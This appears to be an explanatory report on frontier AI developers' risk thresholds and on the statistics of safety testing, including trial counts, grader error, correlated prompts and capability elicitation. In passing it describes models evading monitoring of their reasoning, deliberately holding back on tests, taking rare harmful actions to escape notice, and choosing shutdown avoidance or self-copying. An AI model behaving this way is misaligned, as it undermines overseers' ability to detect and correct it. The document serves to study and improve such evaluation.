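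A simple calculation shows why the rule favors caution. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *L* the expected loss if it does and there are no safeguards, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. Assume for simplicity that safeguards prevent the whole loss. They are then worth adding when *pL* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C/L*. If the loss would be a thousand times the cost, a developer should add safeguards once the probability exceeds 0.1%, rather than wait until the ability is more likely than not.

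The same formula also shows that the rule becomes harder to keep as *C* grows. Filters on biology questions are fairly cheap, and Anthropic (2026) describes the cost of its 2025 protections as reasonable. Other measures cost more. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If the required response is to stop development altogether, *C* becomes enormous, and a company has a strong motive to decide that it can rule out its model having reached the threshold.

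Filters can also block researchers who do legitimate work near the forbidden topics. A less obvious drawback is that "we cannot rule it out" is a less informative finding. It is enough to justify a company's own precautions, but it is a weak argument for asking governments or competitors to act. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the same tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to try to get a clearer answer. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

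The rule also doesn't specify how much evidence is needed to rule something out. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below its threshold for new kinds of weapon based on experts' views of the model's ideas and mistakes. A stricter reader of the same evidence might have considered the question open, and the rule would then have produced the opposite result.

### The thresholds as they now stand

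Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* lists version 3.1 of Google's policy, from 17 April 2026, as the newest. That version added "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, and Google used them in its October report on Gemini 4 Argon.

OpenAI's position is less settled. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May 2026, describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks. According to Constantin, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August. OpenAI still referred readers to the 2025 version on 1 September, when it placed Astra at Critical.

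| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | High: enables novices to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Tracked: the same for significant harm |
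| New weapons | Replaces scarce specialists for a well-funded team, with harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | Critical: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
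| Automated AI research | Replaces all research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Critical: progress substantially faster than historical rates, or full automation of any team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost |
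| Harmful action by the model itself | Heavy reliance on the model, access to sensitive assets, and moderate ability to act alone and conceal it | No threshold in the Preparedness Framework; three exploratory tiers in the governance framework | Tracked: enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control |

All three companies compare their models with a world that has less AI, but their baselines differ, so criteria that look similar in the table can be very different. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, Google uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, uses the best AI models of 2023. A given amount of help looks smaller against Anthropic's baseline than against Google's.

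The governance framework uses exploratory tiers for loss of control. In the second, a model does the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably escape detection by several methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In the third, the model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring, one of the main ways to check whether a model is in this tier, can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks is easier to deal with through monitoring after release. Google has a critical level for manipulation but calls it exploratory.

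### Two tests for automated AI research

The row on AI research has the most precise wording, and Anthropic's version shows how hard precision is to achieve. Its threshold has two alternative tests. The first is whether a model could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second concerns the pace of progress in AI capabilities across the field. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

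Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in a single year, rather than twice the normal ninefold gain, which would be 18. Reaching that rate takes more than doubling what each researcher gets done, because twice the research effort need not produce twice the progress.

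Anthropic has revised this threshold repeatedly. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it asked whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. It revised the test in April and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if progress is constant or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI tools, because Anthropic intends the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. The choice is defensible, but it means AI could do nine tenths of the company's research without meeting either test, as long as people were still needed for the rest and the overall pace held steady.

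OpenAI requires a larger increase, with one form of its Critical level set at five times the 2024 speed of progress, sustained for several months. A developer whose progress had tripled because of automation could be over Anthropic's threshold but well under this one. Google gives no figure for "substantially". Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved. Without a figure, other readers of the same data could disagree about whether an acceleration was substantial and have no way to settle it.

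### Described abilities and comparisons

Most of the criteria in the table describe abilities. Developers can act on these criteria before anyone gets hurt and without estimating how many people would misuse the model, and evaluators can turn the descriptions into tasks. But a model passes if it is dangerous only in ways nobody described. Google explicitly treats any model below all its levels as acceptable for release. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The company restricts Mythos partly because of its hacking ability, so its limits in that area come from decisions made outside the policy.

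Developers can save effort for more important tests by comparing a new model with an earlier one. Google reassesses a later version of a model only if it has gained meaningful ability that could undermine the case for the earlier release. OpenAI ordinarily asks for no extra measures for a smaller model derived from one that was below High. However, small gains can add up unnoticed unless the developer compares each version with the last fully tested model, as METR's template requires.

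A developer can also compare its model with competitors' models. The reasoning is that a release adds little danger if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere. This is called marginal risk, and all three companies leave room for it, on different terms:

- OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.
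- Google counts the abilities and protections of other public models among the factors that determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not require a public announcement when this makes a difference.
- Anthropic must get its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, to approve a Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. If it judges the total risk from the industry to be high, it must also explain how the comparison entered into its reasoning.

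The argument can be correct for each release while the total risk still grows too large, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Ten companies could each add very little risk and together reach a level that none of them would have accepted at the start. OpenAI's duty to stay ahead of the other developer slows this increase but doesn't stop it. A baseline with a fixed date, such as 2021, avoids the problem because it keeps the total increase visible.

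In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer welcomed the new tracked levels but pointed out that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability. This reliance matters most for comparisons, because the company that wants to release a model also chooses what to compare it with. Google accepts that its assessments will often be partly subjective and says it aims for a proportionate balance between safety and innovation.

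### Numerical limits on risk

A numerical risk threshold would avoid the shifting baseline by limiting harm directly. Other industries use such thresholds. Aviation regulators, for example, expect each kind of catastrophic system failure in an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work towards that number because they know how often parts fail and can add backups until the overall failure rate is low enough.

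AI developers have so far published only part of such a threshold. OpenAI's governance framework gives a severity, with figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, but no probability. Google refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, but Google's definition does not give values for them. Anthropic asks whether people become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but does not say how large an increase is significant.

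An invented example shows why they stop there. Suppose a developer accepted at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model would lead to a biological attack that would not otherwise have happened. As long as the chances are small, the added risk is roughly

*N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀),

where *N* is the number of people who try in a year, *p*₀ is each person's chance of success without the model, and *p*₁ is the chance with it. Suppose experts think *N* could be anywhere from 1 to 100, and the difference between the two chances anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The added risk then lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. On the lowest guesses the model passes with room to spare, and on the highest it exceeds the limit a thousandfold.

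Better tests would narrow only part of this range. A controlled trial can provide some evidence of how much a model helps people, although it has to use harmless substitutes for the real task. It can't measure how many people will attempt an attack. Attacks of this kind are very rare, so there is little past data, and attackers, unlike metal fatigue, change their methods in response to safeguards. Whoever sets the limit must also decide whether it applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. If ten developers each pose a risk of 1 in 10,000, the combined risk is about 1 in 1,000.

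A company could still use the estimated probability to set its capability thresholds and then test each model for those capabilities, instead of passing or failing models on the estimate itself. This would put its assumptions in writing, including how many attackers it expects and how much help it considers tolerable. Critics could then dispute those figures, which they can't do with a word like "meaningful". But the company could also pick convenient values within the range and present the result as a measurement, making the estimate seem more precise than it is.

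### Anthropic's change from fixed commitments to arguments

Anthropic, by contrast, has moved away from thresholds set in advance. Its main criterion is now whether a developer can make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. The argument can include evidence that nobody foresaw when designing the tests, such as a new kind of attack or a safeguard that works better than expected. But "strong" has no agreed meaning, and a persuasive writer can get a weak argument accepted. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks that outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments.

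Anthropic introduced the criterion in version 3.0 of its policy, on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had tied each capability level to a set of required safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, quote Anthropic's former description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Readers took this as a promise to pause if the measures weren't ready. Anthropic removed that language and separated the plans it will follow regardless of what competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry. It plans to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It had also committed to security that could stop a state from stealing the weights of more capable models, but that is now a recommendation.

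Anthropic also dropped an earlier warning threshold for AI research, the ability to do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Instead, it promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls non-binding.

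Anthropic said it changed its policy mainly because its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, and because it thought lists of controls for future models were too rigid to write far in advance. It also argued that one developer cannot fix a risk that depends on all of them. If it stopped while less careful companies carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Some of the required protections may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest grade of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive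 measures or a pause.

Critics reply that a limit does not bind a company that can change it. A commitment matters most when it becomes inconvenient, and Anthropic rewrote this one before reaching the levels where it would have been most burdensome. The policy's history partly supports the critics. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that an early threshold, for models that can copy themselves and acquire resources, should trigger more testing instead of stronger safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter protections, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a reason each time, and some of the reasons are good. But an outsider who sees only the revisions cannot easily tell whether Anthropic made them because it had learned something or to make room for its next model.

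Williams and Freund, giving their own views in a piece for the research organisation GovAI, were rather negative at first but became more positive. They think that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a pause would have been a credible signal to governments, and that a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but defends the release will attract much less attention. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They note that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe a conditional promise was binding.

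The promise had always been conditional. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They preferred an open change of policy to a pause that would leave Anthropic behind or an escape clause that would tempt it to understate its own risk. They thought that whether the change does good on balance depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

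Anthropic's two reasons support different parts of the change. The difficulty of writing criteria in advance is a good reason to judge each model by argument, but it does not justify dropping the promise to stop, because a company could promise to stop whenever it failed to make a convincing argument. Only the point about competitors justifies dropping the promise, and it depends on a forecast of what rivals and governments would do, which a company cannot check by testing a model. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, and its own protections fall short of theirs. The first condition would be hard to meet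 because several companies are now close together at the frontier, and the second would not be met if even one competitor with such a model could not make a strong safety argument.

Much therefore depends on who judges the arguments. Williams and Freund complained that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", since the policy requires independent review only when a model crosses the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has also removed important information from the public report. Anthropic partly addressed this in April 2026 by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Unless marginal risk plays a major role, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, still decide whether an argument is strong enough.

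## How much testing does a pass require?

Chance affects test results, so a dangerous model can pass and a safe one can fail. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats certification as a hypothesis test in order to control the first mistake, a Type I error, and measure the second, a Type II error. The evaluator starts by assuming that the model's failure rate is at or above the tolerated limit, and passes the model only if the results would be unlikely under that assumption.

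A stricter cut-off makes a developer less likely to pass an unsafe model but more likely to fail a safe one. Suppose a developer sets a limit of a 5% failure rate and runs 105 trials. The table compares a model exactly at the limit with one that fails 1% of the time.

| Failures allowed in 105 trials | Chance that the 5% model passes | Chance that the 1% model is rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 65% |
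| 1 | 3% | 28% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |

For a given kind of test, only running more trials can reduce both the chance of passing an unsafe model and the chance of rejecting a safe one. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing control policies trained by reinforcement learning, gives sample sizes for 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. An evaluator needs 45 trials if no failures are allowed, 77 if one is allowed and 105 if two are allowed. Each test passes a model with a 5% failure rate about one time in ten, but the three tests reject a model with a 1% failure rate 36%, 18% and 9% of the time, respectively. Allowing no failures therefore takes the fewest trials to meet a fixed standard, but is the most likely to reject a safe model.

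### What a clean run shows

For severe harms, developers hope to see no failures at all. Let *p* be the true failure rate, and suppose that the *n* trials are independent. Each trial is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time is the solution of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is

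*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1%, and a model at that limit would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. To support a claim of less than 1 failure in 100,000 uses, a developer needs about 300,000 clean trials.

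The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's finding that Astra never attacked the surrounding infrastructure in its tests. After 30 tests without an attack, the true attack rate could still be almost 10%, and after 300 it could still be 1%.

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the model's harm rate is below the limit. That probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before testing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a harmful model would get through AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, without giving a harmful response. A model with a true harm rate of 1% would do so only 0.5% of the time, compared with 59% at a rate of 0.1% and 95% at 0.01%. A clean run on AdvBench is therefore strong evidence against common failures but almost none against very rare ones.

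How much testing is enough also depends on how bad each of the two errors would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe. By Kaur's rule, the evidence must then shift the odds toward safe by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% would take 915 clean prompts, and distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% would take 92,097.

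Testing alone is impractical for meeting the standard that aviation regulators set for airliners. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. For ordinary software, it suggests proving mathematically that most inputs are safe and testing only the rest. If a proof covered all but a millionth of the inputs, 3,000 failure-free runs on the remainder would be enough. Developers have no comparable proof for the behaviour of a large language model.

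Developers can reduce the number of trials they need by using more informative tests. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds that much when the harm rate in question is 0.1%. The developer has to measure both success rates, though, starting with a model it knows is unsafe. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones succeeds more often overall, but its failure is only weak evidence that a model is safe. A campaign counts as one trial even if the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message builds on the last.

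### Repeated attempts

A low failure rate per attempt offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

The expected number of failures across all users is the failure rate times the number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies this formula under three definitions of failure. The narrowest includes only harmful answers, a wider one adds any failure to refuse, and the widest also includes gibberish. A developer that publishes a failure rate therefore has to say what it counted as a failure.

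Dangerous tasks for an AI agent usually have several steps, and evaluators may test each step separately because complete successes are rare. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a test record with no successes shows about a long series of attempts. Its example has four steps, with ten failed runs at each. The target is 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever completing the task. The 40 failed runs meet this target for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

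The difference is so large because an agent that loses its progress needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps it needs only four successes in total. With a 1% chance at each step and 100 attempts, the first agent finishes about one time in a million and the second about one time in 54. An agent that can save files and resume its work is closer to the second case. The calculation also assumes that the agent never does better in real use than it did from the evaluators' prepared starting points, an assumption the test does not check.

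### Correlated prompts

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but evaluators often write many prompts from a few templates. If a model handles one prompt safely, it will probably handle others from the same template safely too, so each additional prompt adds less information. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results.

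Suppose 300 prompts come from 12 templates, with 25 prompts each and a correlation of 0.1 within each template. The divisor is 3.4, so the 300 prompts provide about as much evidence as 88 independent ones. If the model passes them all, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3.4% instead of 1%. If prompts from the same template always gave the same result, the 300 would provide only as much evidence as 12, and the limit would be 22%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly where it matters.

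The same problem affects a figure in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The company tested 328 prompts with five responses each, and reported that four prompts had led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The failure rate per prompt has a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and, as Kaur points out, nobody can calculate the failure rate per response because the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

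Whole benchmarks also overlap. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions could replace the full set. Passing all eight is therefore much less reassuring than passing eight unrelated tests.

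### Graders that make mistakes

Large tests need automated graders, usually other language models, which miss some failures. If a grader catches a share *s* of failures, then *n* tests with no detected failures give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/(*ns*) on the failure rate. A grader that misses half of the failures doubles the limit compared with one that catches them all.

False alarms also affect how many flags a pass should allow. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's misuse detector, which has Claude assess each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If a test used a grader with the same error rates, a flawless model would still get about three flags in 300 trials, so the developer could not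 simply require zero flags.

Feng and colleagues adjust the cut-off to allow for both kinds of mistake. If the grader flags a share *t* of real failures and a share *f* of safe answers, a model with failure rate *α* will on average get flags at the rate

*f* + (*t* − *f*) × *α*.

With a limit of 1%, the detector's figures imply that it flags 1.77% of answers from a model at the limit and 1% from a flawless model. The evaluator has to tell these two models apart. To estimate *t* and *f*, the evaluator compares the grader with human labels on a small sample, then lowers the cut-off further to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few human labels with many automated ones.

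This works well for common failures but poorly for rare ones. If people check 100 safe answers, their estimate of a 1% false-positive rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is larger than the 0.77-point gap between the flawless model and the one at the limit.

People can review the flagged answers instead, but they may spend most of their time on false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) reports that only 0.6% of flags were real failures at MagicSchool, which makes AI products for schools. The company then softened its grading rules, chose a suitable grading model for each test, and flagged an answer only when several runs of the grader all agreed. The share of flags that were real failures rose to 49%, and the graders still caught every case in a test set of the worst failures. That set was synthetic, so the result is weaker evidence about subtle failures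 in real lessons.

### Selecting the version that passes

A test result is also weaker evidence of safety if the developer tested many versions and released the one that did best. A model with a failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a developer tests ten equally unsafe snapshots, each on a separate sample of 300 trials, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 40%.

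The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised this concern about the system card for Claude 4. Anthropic had run the same tests on many snapshots and used the results to guide training. nostalgebraist suspected that the company had an unstated rule to keep going until a snapshot passed enough of the tests and then release it. Such a rule guarantees that the released model mostly passes, whether or not training has fixed the underlying problem.

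A developer should still use test results to improve a model, but it needs new tests for the final decision. If it must use the final test to choose among ten snapshots, it can divide the 5% error allowance among them. Each snapshot then needs about 530 clean trials to support the 1% limit, instead of 300. This corrects for luck in the sampling but not for a model that has learned the test. Kaur recommends that developers register their sampling plan and pass criteria in advance, and that independent bodies keep some test prompts secret.

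### Test prompts and real use

A test can bound the failure rate only for prompts like those it contains, even with a perfect grader and a million independent prompts. The model could fail on a kind of request that is common in real use but absent from the test, and the bound would not change.

Kaur compared two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. However, the real queries came mostly from ordinary users, and the benchmarks imitate attackers. The benchmark prompts may resemble real attacks quite well, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. Replaying real conversations can bring a test closer to ordinary use.

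The test task can also be a poor substitute for the real one. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that finds errors testers have added to published laboratory protocols. Finding these errors is not direct evidence that the model could help someone work out why a real experiment failed. More questions of the same kind would make the score more precise, but would not make the task a better substitute.

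### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

The zero-failure bound uses only whether each answer was a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each prompt by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will usually look safe in a single trial, but its elicitation probability is 0.1%. The developer can use the differences between these probabilities in a small sample of prompts to estimate the highest probability in a much larger sample.

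The method transforms the ten highest elicitation probabilities so that they should fall roughly on a straight line, then fits a line to them and extends it to larger numbers of prompts. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor, where *p* is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt expected among them. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. Then −ln *p* has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third each time, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

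To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safeguards to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against samples of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

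The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% were typically off by more than a factor of 1,000. Most of these experiments also measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete answers and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

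They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. These forecasts were fairly accurate too, but the tests were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and a model may behave differently in open-ended work.

The method assumes that real prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that users do not adapt to the model's answers. An attacker who learns from each refusal violates the second assumption. The forecasts also depend on only ten data points, and the researchers checked their accuracy for samples up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Forecasting for a billion uses would require extrapolating much further. The method is good for finding out that a model is riskier than a clean run suggests, but a reassuring forecast should count for less because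 it relies on all these assumptions holding.

### Is a new model safer than the last one?

Developers often make a comparative claim instead of stating a failure rate. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations on designing, running and reporting tests, acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means a better score on evaluations that somebody built. The claim is only as sound as those evaluations. Anthropic uses "safety eval" to mean a propensity test, in which the input may be a harmful request or an innocent but high-risk one, such as a question about a drug dose.

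The guidance covers both how severe a harm would be and whether a response makes it more or less likely. A simple failure count doesn't measure severity, so a new model could fail half as often as the old one and still be more dangerous if its failures were much worse.

Comparing two models also takes more data than setting a limit on one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. This chance is called the test's statistical power. AdvBench has a power of only 23% for the same drop, so a developer that halved its model's harm rate from 1% would probably see no significant improvement on it. None of the eight test sets in the analysis reaches 80%. According to *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), evaluators usually take a benchmark's size from its dataset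 instead of choosing a size that gives the test enough power.

A difference between two models is easier to detect if both get the same prompts and their results are compared prompt by prompt. Suppose an old model fails 10 of 1,000 prompts and a new one fails 5. If we compare only the overall failure rates, the difference could easily be chance. But if the new model's five failures are all among the old model's ten, the models differ on only five prompts, and the new one did better on all five. If the models were equally safe, the new one would do better on all five one time in 32.

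Miller recommended such paired comparisons in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), along with error bars that account for related questions. *evalci* (2026), which provides software for calculating these corrected standard errors, reports that they can be more than three times the usual ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an example of Miller's in which collecting more answers to each question reduced the smallest difference the test could reliably detect from 13.2% to 7.5%. Extra answers reduce only the noise from the model's randomness. To reduce the noise from the choice of questions, the evaluator needs more questions.

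Messing (2026), summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. At that rate, a published margin of plus or minus 2 points should be between 3.3 and 5. Official guidance now includes best practices from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, which cover how outside evaluators choose their objectives and design and run the tests.

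Developers could publish much of what readers need at no expense. Kaur asks for the exact numbers of trials and failures, what counts as one trial, how many answers the model gave to each prompt, and how strongly the results were correlated. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result with the exact numbers of trials and failures behind a harm rate, and none with the correlation.

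## What shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability?

More trials make a score more precise, but they don't show why it is low. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because it refuses, because the testers gave it a poor prompt or the wrong tools, or because it is deliberately holding back. Only the first explanation supports a claim that the model is safe without safeguards. High scores are easier to interpret, because a model that completes a task without leaked answers or cheating has the ability to do it. A developer that wants to rule out an ability therefore has to show that it seriously tried to find it.

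### Elicitation

Better tools can reverse a test result. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic treated a 300-fold speed-up as equal to about 40 hours of expert work. The model reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. With the standard scaffold it reached less than half of that, so a test using only that scaffold would have suggested that the model could not match 40 hours of expert work.

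The number of attempts also matters. A model that solves a task one time in ten will usually fail a single trial, but it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when given 30 attempts at each. Whether to count the best attempt or the average depends on the threat model. A hacker can run each attempted attack and keep the one that works, but a beginner with 30 laboratory plans may not be able to tell which one is sound.

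Refusals can also hide an ability. On three of Anthropic's weapons-related tasks, later snapshots of Opus 4.6 scored worse than earlier ones because they refused more often, while a helpful-only version scored highly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* lists keeping low-refusal models for testing as good practice, because even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with jailbreaks or basic further training.

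Testers can also train the model on the dangerous task. This matters most when attackers could do the same, as they can if the model's weights are public or stolen. If the model still fails, the Forum suggests working out why. The cause may be a bad prompt, which is easy to fix, another problem that might stop some attackers but not others, or a fundamental gap in ability, which is the only real barrier.

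Anthropic reports the highest score that any snapshot achieved on its automated biology tests. This makes it less likely to conclude wrongly that the model lacks a dangerous ability, though picking the best of several results is a mistake when a developer is looking for a version that passes. Elicitation still sometimes fails. Anthropic tried to test whether Opus 4.6 could take harmful actions so rarely that they would escape notice before release, but it found the model "clearly under-elicited" and had no other test of that ability ready.

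Even successful elicitation gives only a lower bound on ability, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework treats it as one. Safety depends on the best result that anyone will get from the model by any method. Testers try only a few methods, so their best result may fall below that maximum. Because methods keep improving after release, the Forum advises developers to leave a margin or to treat a result as valid for a limited time. Attackers might also combine two models that each fail at a different step, which tests of one model at a time would miss.

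### From question sets to controlled trials

Developers can run question sets quickly on every new model, while trials with people can take months. The table lists the main types of evidence, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Evidence | What a low result supports | What a high result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | The model lacks knowledge that the dangerous task requires | The model has the knowledge, though people may not be able to use it |
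| Automated tasks | The model can't complete a necessary step, even with tools | The model can complete that step, though others may still stop an attacker |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists could not get serious help in the time they had | The model gives specialists real help, of unknown size |
| Controlled trials with people | People like the participants gain little, within the margin of error | People do better at this task with the model than without it |

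A low score on a question set or an automated task rules out a threat only if the threat requires the ability tested. The Forum calls such an ability a bottleneck and warns that experts may choose the wrong one. A model that can't think of new weapons might still help an attacker in a way nobody tested.

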